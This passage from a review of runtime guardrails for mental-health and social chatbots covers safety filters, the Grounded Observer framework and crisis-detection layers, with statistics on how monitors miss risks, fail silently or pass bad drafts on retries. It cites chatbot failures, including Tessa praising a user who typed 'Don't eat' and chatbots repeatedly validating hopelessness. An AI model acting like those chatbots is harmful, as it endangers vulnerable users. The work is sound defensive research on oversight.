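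A service can avoid this by defining the safe set over its own conduct. For example, a rule might require the first message after a disclosure of suicidal intent to contain a crisis number. Engineers can write such rules about order and timing in a formal language called temporal logic. A state is safe if the service has never broken the rule. A disclosure changes what the service must send but doesn't itself break the rule. The service always has an admissible action, because it can send the approved crisis message.

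With this definition the proof works again. The service will follow the rule for the whole conversation, whatever the user writes or the model drafts, as long as the system recognises every disclosure and the delivery code works. The first condition is much less likely to hold. A service could avoid having to recognise disclosures by putting the crisis number in every message, but users would probably learn to ignore the number.

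The safe set could instead consist of recoverable states, from which the service can still get help to the user. This is closer to the case of the car and the wall, and it captures more of what people care about. For example, a chatbot would fail this standard if it let a user slowly decline until she no longer wanted help. But a user can close the chat window at any turn. If the service has no other way to reach her, the state is no longer recoverable, and the admissible set is empty again.

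A service could collect an emergency contact at the start, with the user's consent, so that help does not depend on the user staying in the chat. It could also accept a probability of recovery instead of a guarantee, or set a rule about the chatbot's conduct, requiring it to offer help before a user in danger is likely to leave.

Rules about conduct don't guarantee that a service achieves its purpose. Ames and colleagues credit Leslie Lamport with introducing the concept of safety for computer programs in 1977. In this sense, safety means that bad things don't happen, and liveness means that good things eventually do. A chatbot that answered every message with a crisis number would satisfy the crisis rule but help very few people. Forward invariance can't rule out such a chatbot, so a service has to test separately whether its guardrail still lets useful replies through.

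### More than an analogy, in places

The proofs apply best when the state is a record of what the service itself has done. Ramnauth and colleagues give the example of a tutoring system that tracks how negative its recent turns have been and permits only gentler replies as the total approaches a limit. A simple version could allow at most three critical remarks in any five replies. If n is the number of critical remarks in the last five replies, the barrier function is h = 3 − n, and the system can always keep h from falling below zero by choosing an uncritical reply. Ordinary code can enforce this limit without a model of the student, because only the tutor's replies change n. A model still has to recognise critical remarks, so the guarantee covers only the remarks it flags.

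Separating the check from the main model also means the check can keep working when the model changes. The chatbot Tessa lost its guarantee when Cass added generative replies, because the guarantee depended on a fixed list of replies. A separate check between the model and the user would have kept working after the upgrade, as long as Cass still routed every reply through it.

Timing is also a concern in control theory. In a simulated driving task, Pandya and colleagues trained a recovery policy that reached the goal safely in 82% of runs when it drove the whole way. They then used it as the backup for a language-model driver, with a monitor that checked only whether the next action would cause a crash. The backup hardly improved the rate of safe arrivals, because the monitor often raised the alarm too late for the car to recover. A crisis service could make the same mistake if one team tunes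 the detector and another designs the response without agreeing on how much warning the response requires.

These methods are much less effective when the state includes another person's mind. A robot's filter can choose the permitted step closest to the one proposed, but there is no agreed measure of distance between two sentences. Mixing commands is also hard to apply to text, because joining half a diet plan to half a crisis message doesn't produce a compromise between them.

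The theory in Du and Chan's survey is far from covering conversations. They recommend that the language model only adjust goals and settings, while a fast, certified controller keeps the machine stable. A chatbot has no such controller, because its words go directly to the person. Du and Chan also study only engineered networks and exclude human ones. Even for machines, they describe their account of stability as a "design template, not a theorem", and call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

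Pandya and colleagues' results give some idea of how often a filter can fail when it has no proof of safety. Their learned filter, which predicts failures before they happen, did better than the other realistic guardrails they tried in a simulated driving task, but 18.8% of its runs still ended in failure. Even a version with full access to the simulator's state failed in 13.2% of runs.

In another version, the system could only advise a driver simulated by a second language model. The adviser received the correct move at every step, so its task was to phrase that move so that the driver would act on it. Runs failed 15.1% of the time with an ordinary simulated driver and 46.5% of the time with one that followed advice only when it seemed particularly urgent.

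## An observer that filters each reply

The Grounded Observer, which Ramnauth and colleagues designed for conversations, keeps the structure of a safety filter. It uses scores, tolerances and repeated attempts instead of a proof, so the quality of the scores limits how well it can work.

### From draft to delivered reply

The base model writes a draft, and the observer checks it before the user sees it. The observer can be a second copy of the same language model, ordinary program code, or a combination of the two.

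To check a draft, the observer first runs feature extractors, which turn the draft and the conversation so far into scores. One might estimate how frustrated the user is, and another how much empathy the draft shows. Some assess many turns together, for example to detect whether the chatbot keeps ignoring what the user wants. Feature extractors work much like fact extractors, but they usually output a number on a scale. A feature extractor may be a language model, a sentiment analyser or a list of keywords.

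Developers write the rules as overlays, each of which sets a condition on the scores. Ramnauth and colleagues used three types in their deployments. Prohibitory overlays exclude a kind of reply. Transfer overlays steer the system from one kind of reply towards a safer one without banning either. Permissive overlays encourage a kind of reply when certain conditions hold.

When a draft breaks an overlay, the observer briefly describes the fault and scores its size. Each overlay has a rigidity setting, which determines how large a breach the observer will let through. A developer would allow almost no breach of a rule against harmful content, but some leeway on a style rule does little damage and keeps the system from rejecting useful replies.

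If the breach is within the tolerance, the observer sends the draft and gives the base model a correction for later turns, which Ramnauth and colleagues call implicit feedback. If the breach is larger, the observer holds the draft back and asks for another, with an explanation of what was wrong. They call this forced feedback. After a set number of failed attempts, the system can send a fallback from a prepared library. The observer can also hold back a draft that breaks no rule if the observer's confidence in its scores is too low or if two overlays conflict.

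Ramnauth and colleagues summarise the filtering in one formula:

π^O(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · 1{a ∈ A^O(s)}

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the base model writes reply a in state s, and A^O(s) is the set of replies that the observer judges admissible in that state. The term 1{…} equals 1 for a reply in that set and 0 for any other. The sign ∝ means the remaining probabilities are scaled up to add to 1. Suppose the base model gives advice in 50% of its drafts, sympathy in 30% and a question in 20%. If the observer rules out advice, the user gets sympathy 60% of the time and a question 40% of the time.

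The formula describes a system that keeps drawing drafts from the same distribution until one passes. In a real system, forced feedback changes the base model's instructions, so the second draft comes from a different distribution. A real system also limits the number of attempts, so some turns end in a fallback, which the formula leaves out. The set A^O(s) contains every reply the observer accepts, which may include inadmissible ones.

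### A rule about empathy

Ramnauth and colleagues illustrate an overlay with a rule that the chatbot must show empathy when a user is frustrated. One feature extractor gives the user's frustration a score f between 0 and 1, and another gives the draft reply an empathy score e(a) on the same scale. If f is at least a threshold φ, e(a) must be at least τ, which they set at 0.50. In their example, the user's frustration score is 0.82, which is high enough for the rule to apply.

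The deviation, δ = τ − e(a), is the amount by which a draft's empathy score falls short of τ. With τ = 0.50, a draft that scores 0.21 has a deviation of 0.29, and a draft that scores 0.47 has a deviation of 0.03. The observer accepts a draft if δ is no greater than the tolerance ε, so a smaller ε means higher rigidity.

| Empathy score of the draft | Deviation | Tolerance 0.05 | Tolerance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
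| 0.21 | 0.29 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 0.47 | 0.03 | Sent, with a correction for later turns | Rejected |

The tolerance ε has the same effect on which drafts are sent as a lower threshold. The effective cut-off is 0.45 when ε is 0.05, and 0.49 when ε is 0.01. Unlike a lower threshold, the tolerance also triggers a correction to the base model when a draft sent to the user scores between this cut-off and 0.50.

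A tolerance makes the filter more lenient, whereas the margin for sensor error made the robot's filter stricter. If the empathy score can be up to 0.10 too high, a service that wants true empathy of at least 0.50 should require a measured score of at least 0.60. With a tolerance of 0.05, the observer accepts a measured score of 0.45, and the true value could be as low as 0.35. Ramnauth and colleagues chose these numbers as an illustration and gave no error for either score. A difference of 0.03 might well be noise in a real empathy classifier.

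Misreading the user's frustration does more damage. Say φ is 0.60 and the extractor scores it at 0.55 when the frustration should be 0.82. The rule then doesn't apply, and the draft with an empathy score of 0.21 goes out uncorrected, with no record of a problem. Raising the rigidity doesn't help, because the tolerance matters only once the rule applies. Ramnauth and colleagues warn that enforcement "may fail silently" when the system can't reliably detect a user's emotions, the social context or an implied meaning.

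The rule can also permit harm even when it works as written. The chatbots in the TherapyProbe transcripts kept validating a user's growing hopelessness, and those replies would probably have scored well on empathy. To catch them, a service would need another overlay, such as the limit on consecutive validating replies that Chandra and colleagues suggest.

### What repeated attempts cost

Suppose that 40% of the base model's drafts are admissible in some state, and that the drafts are independent. The chance that five in a row are rejected is then 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. With three attempts it would be 21.6%, and it takes nine to bring it down to about 1%. If every turn of a 20-turn conversation were this difficult, the chance of at least one fallback with five attempts per turn would be 80%. Users would see the fallback regularly, so a service should write and test it with that in mind.

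Assuming that drafts are independent is optimistic, because a base model that misinterprets the user in one draft will probably do so in the others. Suppose that 80% of drafts are admissible in half of all states and none are in the other half. The average is still 40%, but all five attempts would fail about half the time. Feedback should help in such cases because it identifies what the base model needs to change, but a developer would have to measure how much it helps.

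Repeated attempts also increase the chance that the observer will miss a bad draft. Suppose the observer accepts every good draft and misses 5% of the bad ones. If 40% of drafts are good, the system delivers a bad reply on 3% of turns when it sends the fallback after the first rejection, and on 6.6% when it allows five attempts. If only 10% of drafts are good, the figures are 4.5% and 17%.

Retrying is therefore most dangerous in the states where the base model does worst. Ramnauth and colleagues note that a service that needs stronger guarantees can send a fallback reply instead of a new draft. That seems right for anything close to a crisis, with retries kept for problems such as tone and length.

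### Small talk

The framework's first use was in casual conversation, where mistakes are mostly harmless but people notice them at once. *More than Chit-Chat* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2024) began by testing language models without an observer. Three volunteers held 150 text conversations with GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 over 15 days. Two assistants rated the lines on five-point scales without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The models averaged 4.55 for wordiness, compared with 1.23 for the people, and 1.88 for coherence, compared with 4.56.

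The models also became wordier, more specific and less coherent as a conversation went on, by about a tenth of a point per line on each scale, or about one point over ten lines. Nobody was pressing these models to break a rule, so the drift can't be a response to the kind of pressure that simulated patients apply. Part of it may come from the subject, because people tend to get into details as they talk. The drift was also in style, and developers have long since replaced these models.

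One volunteer complained that the chatbot amplified whatever feeling they expressed, good or bad. Ramnauth and colleagues call these exchanges emotional loops. They were studying chat about hobbies and the weather, yet a version of the repeated-validation problem appeared there too.

#### How the observer scored small talk

For the observer study, one copy of GPT-3.5 wrote the replies and another acted as the observer. The observer received computed scores for each draft and not the full text. The scores covered the four qualities that the assistants had rated:

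- Brevity was a limit on the number of tokens.
- Tone came from VADER, a rule-based sentiment tool. The system combined a weighted score for the whole reply with an average of weighted scores for its sentences. The result ran from −1 to +1, and the observer treated anything at or below −0.75 as invalid.
- Specificity was a count of names and descriptive words, relative to the highest counts in the volunteers' own lines.
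- Coherence was a statistical measure of how much new information a reply added to the one before it.

The observer also measured how close each draft was to words such as "help" and "assist", because the models kept offering unwanted assistance.

All of these scores measure only surface features of the text. Tessa's reply congratulating a woman who had typed "Don't eat" was short, upbeat and free of names, so it would probably have passed. The observer was built for chit-chat, so its overlays would be close to useless in an eating-disorder service. The framework can be reused in a new setting, but most of the feature extractors and overlays have to be rewritten.

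The observer also enforced its rules loosely. To keep the conversation quick, it required a new draft only some of the time, partly at random, and at most three times per reply. Out of 250 replies, 106 received implicit feedback and went to the user unchanged, while 14 received forced feedback and had to be redrafted. This means that 88% of the replies the observer found fault with still reached the user as written. The study therefore mainly tests steering a model with corrections and includes very little blocking.

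Those 14 replies took 23 further drafts. If all 14 were eventually acceptable, 61% of the redrafts succeeded, compared with 40% in the invented example. At that rate, if the drafts are independent, three attempts would all fail about 6% of the time.

#### Results with people

The same three volunteers held 50 text conversations with the observer version. Its replies were significantly more concise, more positive, less specific and more coherent than those of GPT-3.5 alone, and closer to the volunteers' own. The observer sessions came after the baseline sessions, so practice could account for some of the difference.

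Ramnauth and colleagues then put both versions into Jibo, a small tabletop robot with an expressive body. Twenty-five volunteers, averaging 25 years old, had three conversations with each version in random order, about 40 minutes in all. Twenty-one volunteers were dissatisfied with the plain version's replies, which they found rambling or dry. With the observer, 23 described the replies in terms such as natural or relevant. The team grouped these comments informally and did not use a rating scale.

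In a more formal comparison, 100 people recruited online watched videos of both versions and rated them on ten-point scales. The observer version scored higher by 1.53 points for human-likeness, 1.50 for naturalness, 1.01 for responsiveness and 1.84 for casualness. These differences are sizeable, but all the raters saw videos of the same five volunteers, so the ratings cover only a small number of conversations.

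The bigger weakness is the baseline, which had only a one-sentence prompt to be a friendly companion who makes casual small talk. The prompt didn't include the rules to keep replies under twenty words, avoid offering help, and ask one question at a time. A longer prompt might have closed much of the gap. So might a standard reminder of the rules on every turn, which would imitate the implicit feedback without an observer. The results show that the observer beats a minimal prompt, but not which part of the observer caused the improvement or whether a simpler method would have done as well.

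### Practice at home

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2025), in *A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD*, used the small-talk observer in a training robot for adults with autism spectrum disorder (ASD). They first surveyed 50 adults who reported a clinical diagnosis. Forty-eight wanted to improve skills central to small talk, such as starting a conversation or keeping up a balanced exchange. Only ten had ever received formal training in casual conversation.

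The robot then worked in participants' homes for a week without a researcher present. Each day, during hours the participant had chosen, it held several short conversations and gave feedback after each one and at the end of the session. Ramnauth and colleagues report that participants enjoyed the training, made notable progress in starting conversations and in eye contact, and considered the system valuable.

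Those results reflect the whole system, including daily practice, feedback and a physical robot. An improvement in eye contact probably came more from the robot's body and the practice than from an observer that filters sentences. The week does at least show that the system could run in ordinary homes.

In a later account of the framework, Ramnauth and colleagues describe a larger role for the observer. It still filtered the robot's wording, but under stricter rules. High-rigidity overlays prohibited emotionally intense language, abrupt changes of topic and sudden increases in the conversation's difficulty. Looser overlays shaped pacing and repetition. Others kept the robot in the role of a training partner, so that it didn't present itself as a friend or offer counselling it wasn't qualified to give. The observer also looked for patterns over several turns, such as a participant's continued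 failure to respond.

The system also controlled whether a conversation started. A camera estimated how many people were in the room, and an audio classifier distinguished live conversation from a television or a phone call. If several people were present and seemed to be talking, the robot skipped the session. Ramnauth and colleagues write that doing nothing was often the most important safety behaviour in practice.

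This part of the system comes closer to meeting the control engineers' conditions than any filter on wording does, because it has only two actions, start or wait, and ordinary code can enforce the choice. Waiting is almost always safe because a missed practice session harms nobody, an advantage that a crisis service doesn't have. The robot's decision still depends on a camera and microphone in a noisy home, so the code can guarantee only that the robot won't start when the sensors report a conversation.

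The team also used automatic scripts to detect a failed camera, microphone or data file, and researchers could log in remotely to fix problems. This maintenance matters for the guardrail as well as the data, because an observer whose microphone has failed may keep approving replies based on an outdated state.

### A robot for school de-escalation rooms

Many American schools have a quiet room where an adult can take a child who is overwhelmed in class. RESET, short for Robot-Enhanced Social-Emotional Therapy, put a robot in such a room, where it worked autonomously for a month with pupils from kindergarten to fifth grade. Some of the pupils had diagnoses such as autism, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder. According to Ramnauth's research poster, *Building Intelligent Robots for Social Therapy*, the deployment took place in New York City public schools.

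The aim was to help children recover sooner and miss less class time, so the obvious measure is how long they took to return to class with and without the robot. The paper on RESET won a best paper award at RO-MAN, a conference on communication between robots and people, according to Ramnauth's CV (2025). The later account by Ramnauth and colleagues describes the design and the lessons they drew, and leaves the outcomes to the earlier paper. Those lessons are the designers' own observations, and the account gives no recovery times to support them.

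The robot could make small talk, lead breathing exercises, guide a child in exploring the surroundings, or draw and tell stories with the child. Each activity had its own observer and its own overlays. In the drawing activity, for example, the robot could encourage a child but not give instructions. A supervising observer determined whether the robot should begin, stay silent, stop an activity or switch to another. It could switch the robot from conversation to a breathing exercise if a child was fixated on one topic, or stop the prompting if a child repeatedly refused to answer.

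The supervising observer relied mainly on signals such as long silences, repeated refusals, rapid changes of topic and the child getting more upset. The content of the activities came from templates, so there was less free text to filter. RESET therefore tests choosing between prepared activities more than it tests checking what a language model writes. This design may be more useful for most services, because a person can review every template in advance. But as Tessa showed, prepared text can still do harm at the wrong moment, so the choice of activity has to be right.

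Splitting the work between levels also makes failures easier to trace. If a session went badly, the team could ask whether the supervisor chose the wrong activity or the robot carried out the right one badly. Those explanations are harder to separate with a single filter over a single model.

#### When helpful behaviour is the problem

A chatbot's usual aims can be wrong for a child in distress. Ramnauth and colleagues found that an upset child often needed fewer questions, shorter sentences or silence. Their overlays therefore suppressed detail and unrequested advice, which developers normally train models to provide. The robot also sometimes had to interrupt a child who was stuck on one subject, or end an unproductive conversation. An observer that enforced ordinary politeness would have rejected those actions.

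This makes the overlays much harder to write. The same interruption may calm one child and upset another, and the set of acceptable options can shrink within seconds as a child's state changes. An observer that detects the change late will apply the rules for a calm child to one who is already in distress.

Delay also has a different effect in de-escalation than in small talk. Six volunteers in the small-talk study commented on pauses from the robot with the observer, and all six liked them, calling them thoughtful or human-like. Ramnauth and colleagues warn that in de-escalation, a suitable reply that comes late can seem dismissive and make things worse. The number of attempts an observer can make therefore depends on the user's state as well as on computing costs, and in a tense moment there may be time for only one.

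The school staff were also part of the system, and the robot had to fit into their routines without adding to their work. Ramnauth and colleagues argue that staff should be able to audit and override the robot's behaviour, which an overlay can't do for them.

### What the three deployments can't establish

The claims for the framework have become more modest. In the abstract of its first version, *A Grounded Observer Framework for Establishing Guardrails for Foundation Models* (2024), the same three researchers promised "behavioral guarantees". In 2026, Ramnauth and colleagues wrote that the framework provides no absolute guarantee, because the observer works with approximate scores and an approximate picture of the state. They added that the overlays may also be incomplete or wrong.

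The later position is right. The small-talk version sent most of the replies its observer found fault with, so it didn't even guarantee that an objection would stop a reply.

Ramnauth and colleagues also agree with critics that the case studies don't prove the observer performs best or beats other methods in controlled tests. They present the studies as evidence that such a system can be built and can run with real users, and that evidence is convincing. The three deployments tested different things. The small-talk study compared the observer with a baseline, but the baseline was weak and the stakes were low. The home and school deployments involved people who could come to real harm, but the observer was one part of a larger intervention, and its separate effect is unknown.

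Another problem is that all three deployments used models older than GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. Ramnauth and colleagues argue that stronger models need runtime guardrails even more, because they can do more and so can fail in more ways. That is plausible for models that take actions, but less convincing for small talk, where the main faults were long answers and unwanted help. A current model with a decent prompt may avoid most of those faults, and the 2024 experiment would take few resources to repeat.

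### Proposed extensions

Ramnauth and colleagues propose three additions but have tested none of them. One is the lookahead check for crisis conversations, which would add to the computation and delay of retrying. If the observer simulated ten possible user messages for each of five drafts, a single turn could require 50 extra model calls before the user received a reply.

Another is adaptive rigidity, which would replace a fixed tolerance with one that tightens as the conversation approaches a limit. The example is the tutor that keeps a running total of its negative remarks. The tutor could say plainly that an answer is wrong while the total is far from the limit. Very close to the limit, the observer would require a repair, such as encouragement or a supportive question, as well as gentler wording. If the observer missed some of the negative remarks, it would overestimate the remaining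 margin and tighten the rule too late.

The most ambitious proposal uses several observers, each responsible for one family of rules, and a separate module that combines their verdicts. The module could take a majority vote, add up weighted scores, or send a draft only if every observer accepts it. Ramnauth and colleagues describe the permitted replies as the intersection of the sets that each observer permits, but this is true only if every observer must accept the draft.

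A majority vote would be a serious mistake for safety rules. Suppose one observer checks for signs of suicide risk, another checks tone and a third checks factual accuracy. A warm and accurate reply that ignored a suicidal message would pass by two votes to one. Requiring a unanimous vote avoids this but rejects more good replies. If each observer wrongly rejects 10% of good drafts, independently, together they reject 27%. A unanimous vote would also miss as many crises as the suicide-risk observer alone, because the other two don't check for them. A service that wants fewer misses would need several observers checking the same rule, preferably built in different ways so that they don't all make the same mistake.

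Disagreement between observers could still be a useful warning. Ramnauth and colleagues suggest that the system could respond by asking a clarifying question, expressing uncertainty or switching to a fallback. The warning would be most useful where the observers' tasks overlap, because an objection to a reply's tone doesn't conflict with approval of its facts.

They also suggest turning a user's feedback into a temporary overlay or a new threshold. A user who finds the tutor too blunt could then get gentler corrections at once, without retraining. In a mental-health service, a user in danger could use the same feature to tell the chatbot to stop asking about suicide, so the service would have to keep some overlays outside users' control.

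## Detecting a crisis across turns and changing the reply

The Grounded Observer checks a reply that the model has already drafted. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer that acts before the model writes its reply. It checks what the user has written for signs of danger to the user or other people, and changes the model's instructions if it finds any.

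### One message through three stages

Suppose a man has been talking to a support chatbot about losing his job. In his seventh message he mentions that he gave his tools to his nephew because he won't need them. In his ninth he writes, "I just want this to be over by the weekend."

On its own, that sentence could be about a house move. The layer's first stage is a classifier that labels each user message as safe, self-harm or harm to others, and its input includes all the earlier turns. Read alongside the remark about the tools, the ninth message looks much worse, and the classifier would probably flag it. The classifier has only four billion parameters because it has to run on every message while the user waits. Areias and colleagues tuned it to catch as many risky messages as possible, since no later stage examines the messages it passes. This tuning causes more false alarms, for example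 on messages about old traumas or figures of speech such as "drowning in work".

The second stage, the pass-gate, removes some of those false alarms. It is a larger model, GPT-5-chat, that reviews only the flagged messages, using a written escalation policy in its prompt. Under the policy, it should clear metaphors, academic discussion, and past events with no sign of current risk. If a statement is ambiguous, the chatbot should ask what the user means before it escalates. The man hasn't said what will be over, so the chatbot should ask him.

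The pass-gate runs a second model call on messages that may be urgent, which adds a delay. It can cancel flags but not add them, so it can only lower sensitivity. Areias and colleagues measured its effect on sensitivity and false alarms using two sets of single messages. On prompts that people had written for a public NVIDIA dataset, the pass-gate cut the false-alarm rate from 10.0% to 1.6%, and sensitivity fell from 0.888 to 0.877. On mental-health posts from Reddit, the false-alarm rate fell from 7.5% to 5.9%, and sensitivity from 0.890 to 0.881. Sensitivity fell by about one percentage point on both sets, but false alarms fell much less on the Reddit posts, which are probably closer to what a distressed person would type.

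If the pass-gate confirms a risk, the third stage adds a protocol to the chatbot's instructions. For self-harm, the model should acknowledge the disclosure, state its concern openly, and offer a crisis line such as 988 if the danger seems imminent. It should then continue the conversation. For threats to others, it should ask about current risk without investigating names or places. The system also tracks recent turns so that the guidance stays in force without the crisis script restarting at every message. Tessa, which had no such memory, kept asking a user its crisis questions for ten lines after she had said no.

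Inserting a protocol lets the model fit its reply to the conversation, which a fixed crisis message can't do. But the protocol is still a prompt, and nothing in the layer checks whether the reply follows it. In control engineering terms, the layer monitors the conversation and instructs the model but has no safety filter on the reply.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pair of detectors in Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. A sensitive classifier raises flags, and a slower language model verifies them. Ash handles a confirmed suicide risk differently, by displaying a banner with crisis resources. Ordinary code can guarantee that the banner appears after a confirmed flag, whatever the chatbot writes, but the banner doesn't improve a bad reply underneath it. A service could use both methods, because they fail in different ways.

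### The test with simulated patients

Areias and colleagues built 200 patient profiles from CRADLE Bench, a collection of Reddit posts that clinicians had labelled for crisis risk. They drew equally on safe, self-harm and harm-to-others scenarios, and rewrote the last group from the viewpoint of the person intending harm. A language model then played each patient in conversations with GPT-5-chat and with Qwen3.5-27B, an open-source model. This produced 662 conversations totalling 9,348 turns.

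Five licensed psychologists labelled the risk in each user message without knowing whether the layer was on. If they found a risk, they also rated the chatbot's response. Proper escalation meant that the chatbot responded clearly and with the right urgency, and did not move on until it had addressed the problem.

| Response to the risk | GPT-5-chat, layer off | GPT-5-chat, layer on | Qwen3.5-27B, layer off | Qwen3.5-27B, layer on |
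|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper escalation | 62.9% (27.9–85.9) | 88.5% (68.6–96.7) | 28.3% (14.0–45.0) | 87.5% (66.0–96.0) |
| Too weak | 31.5% | 6.2% | 63.9% | 4.3% |
| No meaningful response | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Too strong | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 8.1% |

These percentages are estimates from a statistical model that allows for stricter and more lenient psychologists, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. Although the levels are very uncertain, proper escalation clearly rose, by 25.6 percentage points for GPT-5-chat (7.2 to 50.0) and by 59.2 for Qwen (39.3 to 73.5). The psychologists also rated how well the chatbot preserved its rapport with the patient. Those ratings rose slightly for Qwen and did not clearly change for GPT-5-chat.

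Even without the layer, the two models almost never ignored a risk. Their usual fault was a weak response, such as listing general resources or returning to ordinary conversation too soon. A developer might be able to fix this without a detector by putting the whole crisis protocol in the system prompt from the first turn, but the study didn't test this simpler option. Areias and colleagues cite earlier work in which more than a third of responses remained inappropriate despite prompts of this kind, but only a direct comparison would show how much the detector adds. Areias and colleagues also wrote both the protocol and the scoring rubric, which have similar requirements, so a model that followed the protocol was likely to score well.

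The comparison provides little evidence about crises that the layer misses. It used 400 conversations with the layer on, two for each profile, and 262 that continued with the layer off after the first confirmed escalation. Up to that point, each of the 262 was identical to one of the 400. The difference between the two groups therefore mostly reflects what the protocol adds once detection has succeeded.

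Qwen was also paired with a stronger model, GPT-5-chat, which served as the pass-gate in both arms. Areias and colleagues recommend the layer for places where open-source models are the only realistic choice. A service there would need a different pass-gate, and its results could be worse.

#### How often and how early the layer noticed

In the 400 conversations with the layer on, its sensitivity was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.95) and its specificity was 0.85 (0.78 to 0.91). Whenever the layer labelled a conversation as self-harm, the psychologists did too, so all its false alarms on safe conversations were for harm to others. This broad category includes threats, controlling behaviour towards a partner, and signs that a child or dependent adult is living in unsafe conditions.

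Those figures are for whole conversations, in which the layer has many chances to detect a risk. For single turns, its sensitivity was only 0.57, with a specificity of 0.96. Some missed turns do no harm because the protocol stays in force once triggered, but if the layer misses the first risky turn, the model replies without the protocol.

The layer's first flag came an average of 1.9 turns away from the first psychologist's (interval 1.43 to 2.39), a gap that Areias and colleagues describe as a delay. The median was zero, so the layer was on time in at least half of the conversations, and the delay in the others must have averaged nearly four turns or more. The conversations averaged 14 turns, so a late flag could leave much of a conversation without the protocol.

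Areias and colleagues found no sign that detection got worse in longer conversations. Sensitivity to any kind of risk was 0.91 in conversations of up to 10 turns, 0.92 in those of 11 to 18, and 0.93 in those of 19 or more. But the longest group had only 47 conversations. A long conversation also gives the layer more chances to raise a flag, so its sensitivity on each turn could have fallen without lowering these figures. The researchers also excluded any conversation that reached 50 turns, so the results don't cover the very long exchanges in which OpenAI saw safeguards weaken.

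Areias and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated patients probably lacked some of the ambiguity and inconsistency of real people in a crisis. Nine of the ten authors work for Sword Health, which sponsored the study, and the tenth has received an honorarium from it. The five psychologists came from outside the company and were paid by the hour. The company has published the annotated conversations, so other researchers can check the labels and recalculate the results.

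### Two other detectors

The layer's classifier is a revised version of one that Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues trained for Sword Health and described in *MindGuard* (2026). To get enough examples of crises, which are rare in real conversations, they had the language model GLM-4.6 play patients and two models tuned for mental-health conversations play the therapist. GLM-4.6 then labelled the 5,812 patient messages used for training.

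The labelling model had access to each complete conversation, including the turns after the message it was labelling. Labels made this way can teach a classifier to recognise early signs of a crisis, because they take later turns into account. They may also teach it to flag ambiguous messages that are not followed by a crisis in most real conversations. Farinhas and colleagues chose this design to get better labels, but a deployed classifier has only the turns so far.

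The test set is more realistic than the training data. Ten psychologists played patients in 67 conversations with a chatbot, and three other psychologists labelled the 1,134 messages by majority vote. They labelled only 42 messages (3.7%) as unsafe.

The larger MindGuard model, with eight billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.982, which is the probability that it gives a random unsafe message a higher risk score than a random safe one. Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose classifier of the same size, had an AUROC of 0.970. When each model was set to catch 90% of the unsafe messages, or 38 in this test, MindGuard wrongly flagged 3.1% of the safe messages (about 34) and Llama Guard flagged 6.6% (about 72). MindGuard's advantage is useful, but the test had only 42 unsafe messages, so labeling one or two messages differently could noticeably change the comparison.

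Farinhas and colleagues also tested what happens when a flag triggers a safety instruction to the chatbot. A simulated patient began with an everyday problem and disclosed a crisis at a scripted turn. GLM-4.6, this time in the therapist's role, carried on with ordinary therapy in 25.1% of the conversations without a classifier and 7.6% with the smaller MindGuard model. However, GLM-4.6 was also the judge in this test, and it had labelled MindGuard's training data. If GLM-4.6 misses some kinds of risk, MindGuard may have learned to miss them too, and the judge would not count them as failures.

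*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest scores. Its filter, from the company Verily, is a language model with a detailed clinical prompt. It checks single messages for eight kinds of crisis, including psychosis, abuse and eating-disorder behaviour. On 1,800 simulated messages, its sensitivity was 0.990 and its specificity was 0.992. These figures come from the October 2025 preprint, and npj Digital Medicine published a later version in 2026.

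The test was much easier than it sounds, because 91% of the 900 crisis messages stated the danger outright, as in "I want to kill myself". The 900 other messages were about things like appointments, insurance and laboratory results. A filter can separate those two groups without being able to tell a metaphor from a threat, or grief from suicidal intent, which is what the pass-gate is meant to do.

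On 794 human-written messages from the NVIDIA dataset, the Verily filter's sensitivity stayed at 0.982, but its specificity fell to 0.859, so false alarms rose from 0.8% to 14.1% of safe messages. Specificity was 0.899 for OpenAI's moderation model and 0.886 for NVIDIA's own guardrail, though the differences were not statistically significant. Both models were less sensitive than the Verily filter, with the OpenAI model scoring 0.882 and the NVIDIA model 0.907.

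On the simulated messages, the OpenAI model caught only 41.9% of the crises. This result reflects the model's purpose as much as its accuracy, because OpenAI didn't design its categories to cover everything Verily's do. A service that relies on a general moderation filter to detect crises can still expect similar gaps.

### When clinicians disagree

The three studies set their targets in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare.

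| | Areias and colleagues | Farinhas and colleagues | Nelson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's side written by | A language model | Psychologists playing patients | Language models |
| Labelled by | Three or five psychologists per conversation | Three psychologists | Two clinicians, both authors |
| Counts as a risk if | One psychologist flags it | A majority flags it | Both agree after discussion |
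| Agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.79 per conversation, 0.60 per turn | 0.57 per turn | 0.99 per message |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.92 and 0.85 per conversation | 0.90 and 0.97 per turn | 0.990 and 0.992 per message |

The psychologists in Areias and colleagues' study mostly agreed on whether a conversation contained a risk, but they agreed less on where the risk began. When they chose different starting points, these were 1.97 turns apart on average. Harm to others caused more disagreement than self-harm, because the psychologists had to judge whether a threat was specific enough to act on. All five had trained in cognitive-behavioural therapies, so a panel with more varied training might have agreed less.

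The three psychologists in Farinhas and colleagues' study agreed unanimously on 94.4% of messages, but their agreement score was only 0.57. Most messages were plainly safe, so agreement on those is weak evidence that they judged risk consistently. They disagreed on about 63 messages, more than the 42 that were ultimately labelled unsafe. If one vote had been enough to label a message unsafe, as in Areias and colleagues' study, the total would have been roughly 63 to 105.

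The near-perfect agreement in Nelson and colleagues' study probably reflects how clear their simulated messages were. When two of the authors reviewed the NVIDIA messages, they changed 55 of the 794 labels, 26 from safe to unsafe and 29 from unsafe to safe.

#### One conversation, three verdicts

Suppose five psychologists read the conversation with the man who lost his job. One flags his seventh message, about the tools. Two more flag the ninth, another flags the tenth, and the last never sees a current risk. If the layer flags the ninth message, it is two turns late if one psychologist's flag is enough, on time if a majority is needed, and raising a false alarm if all five must agree.

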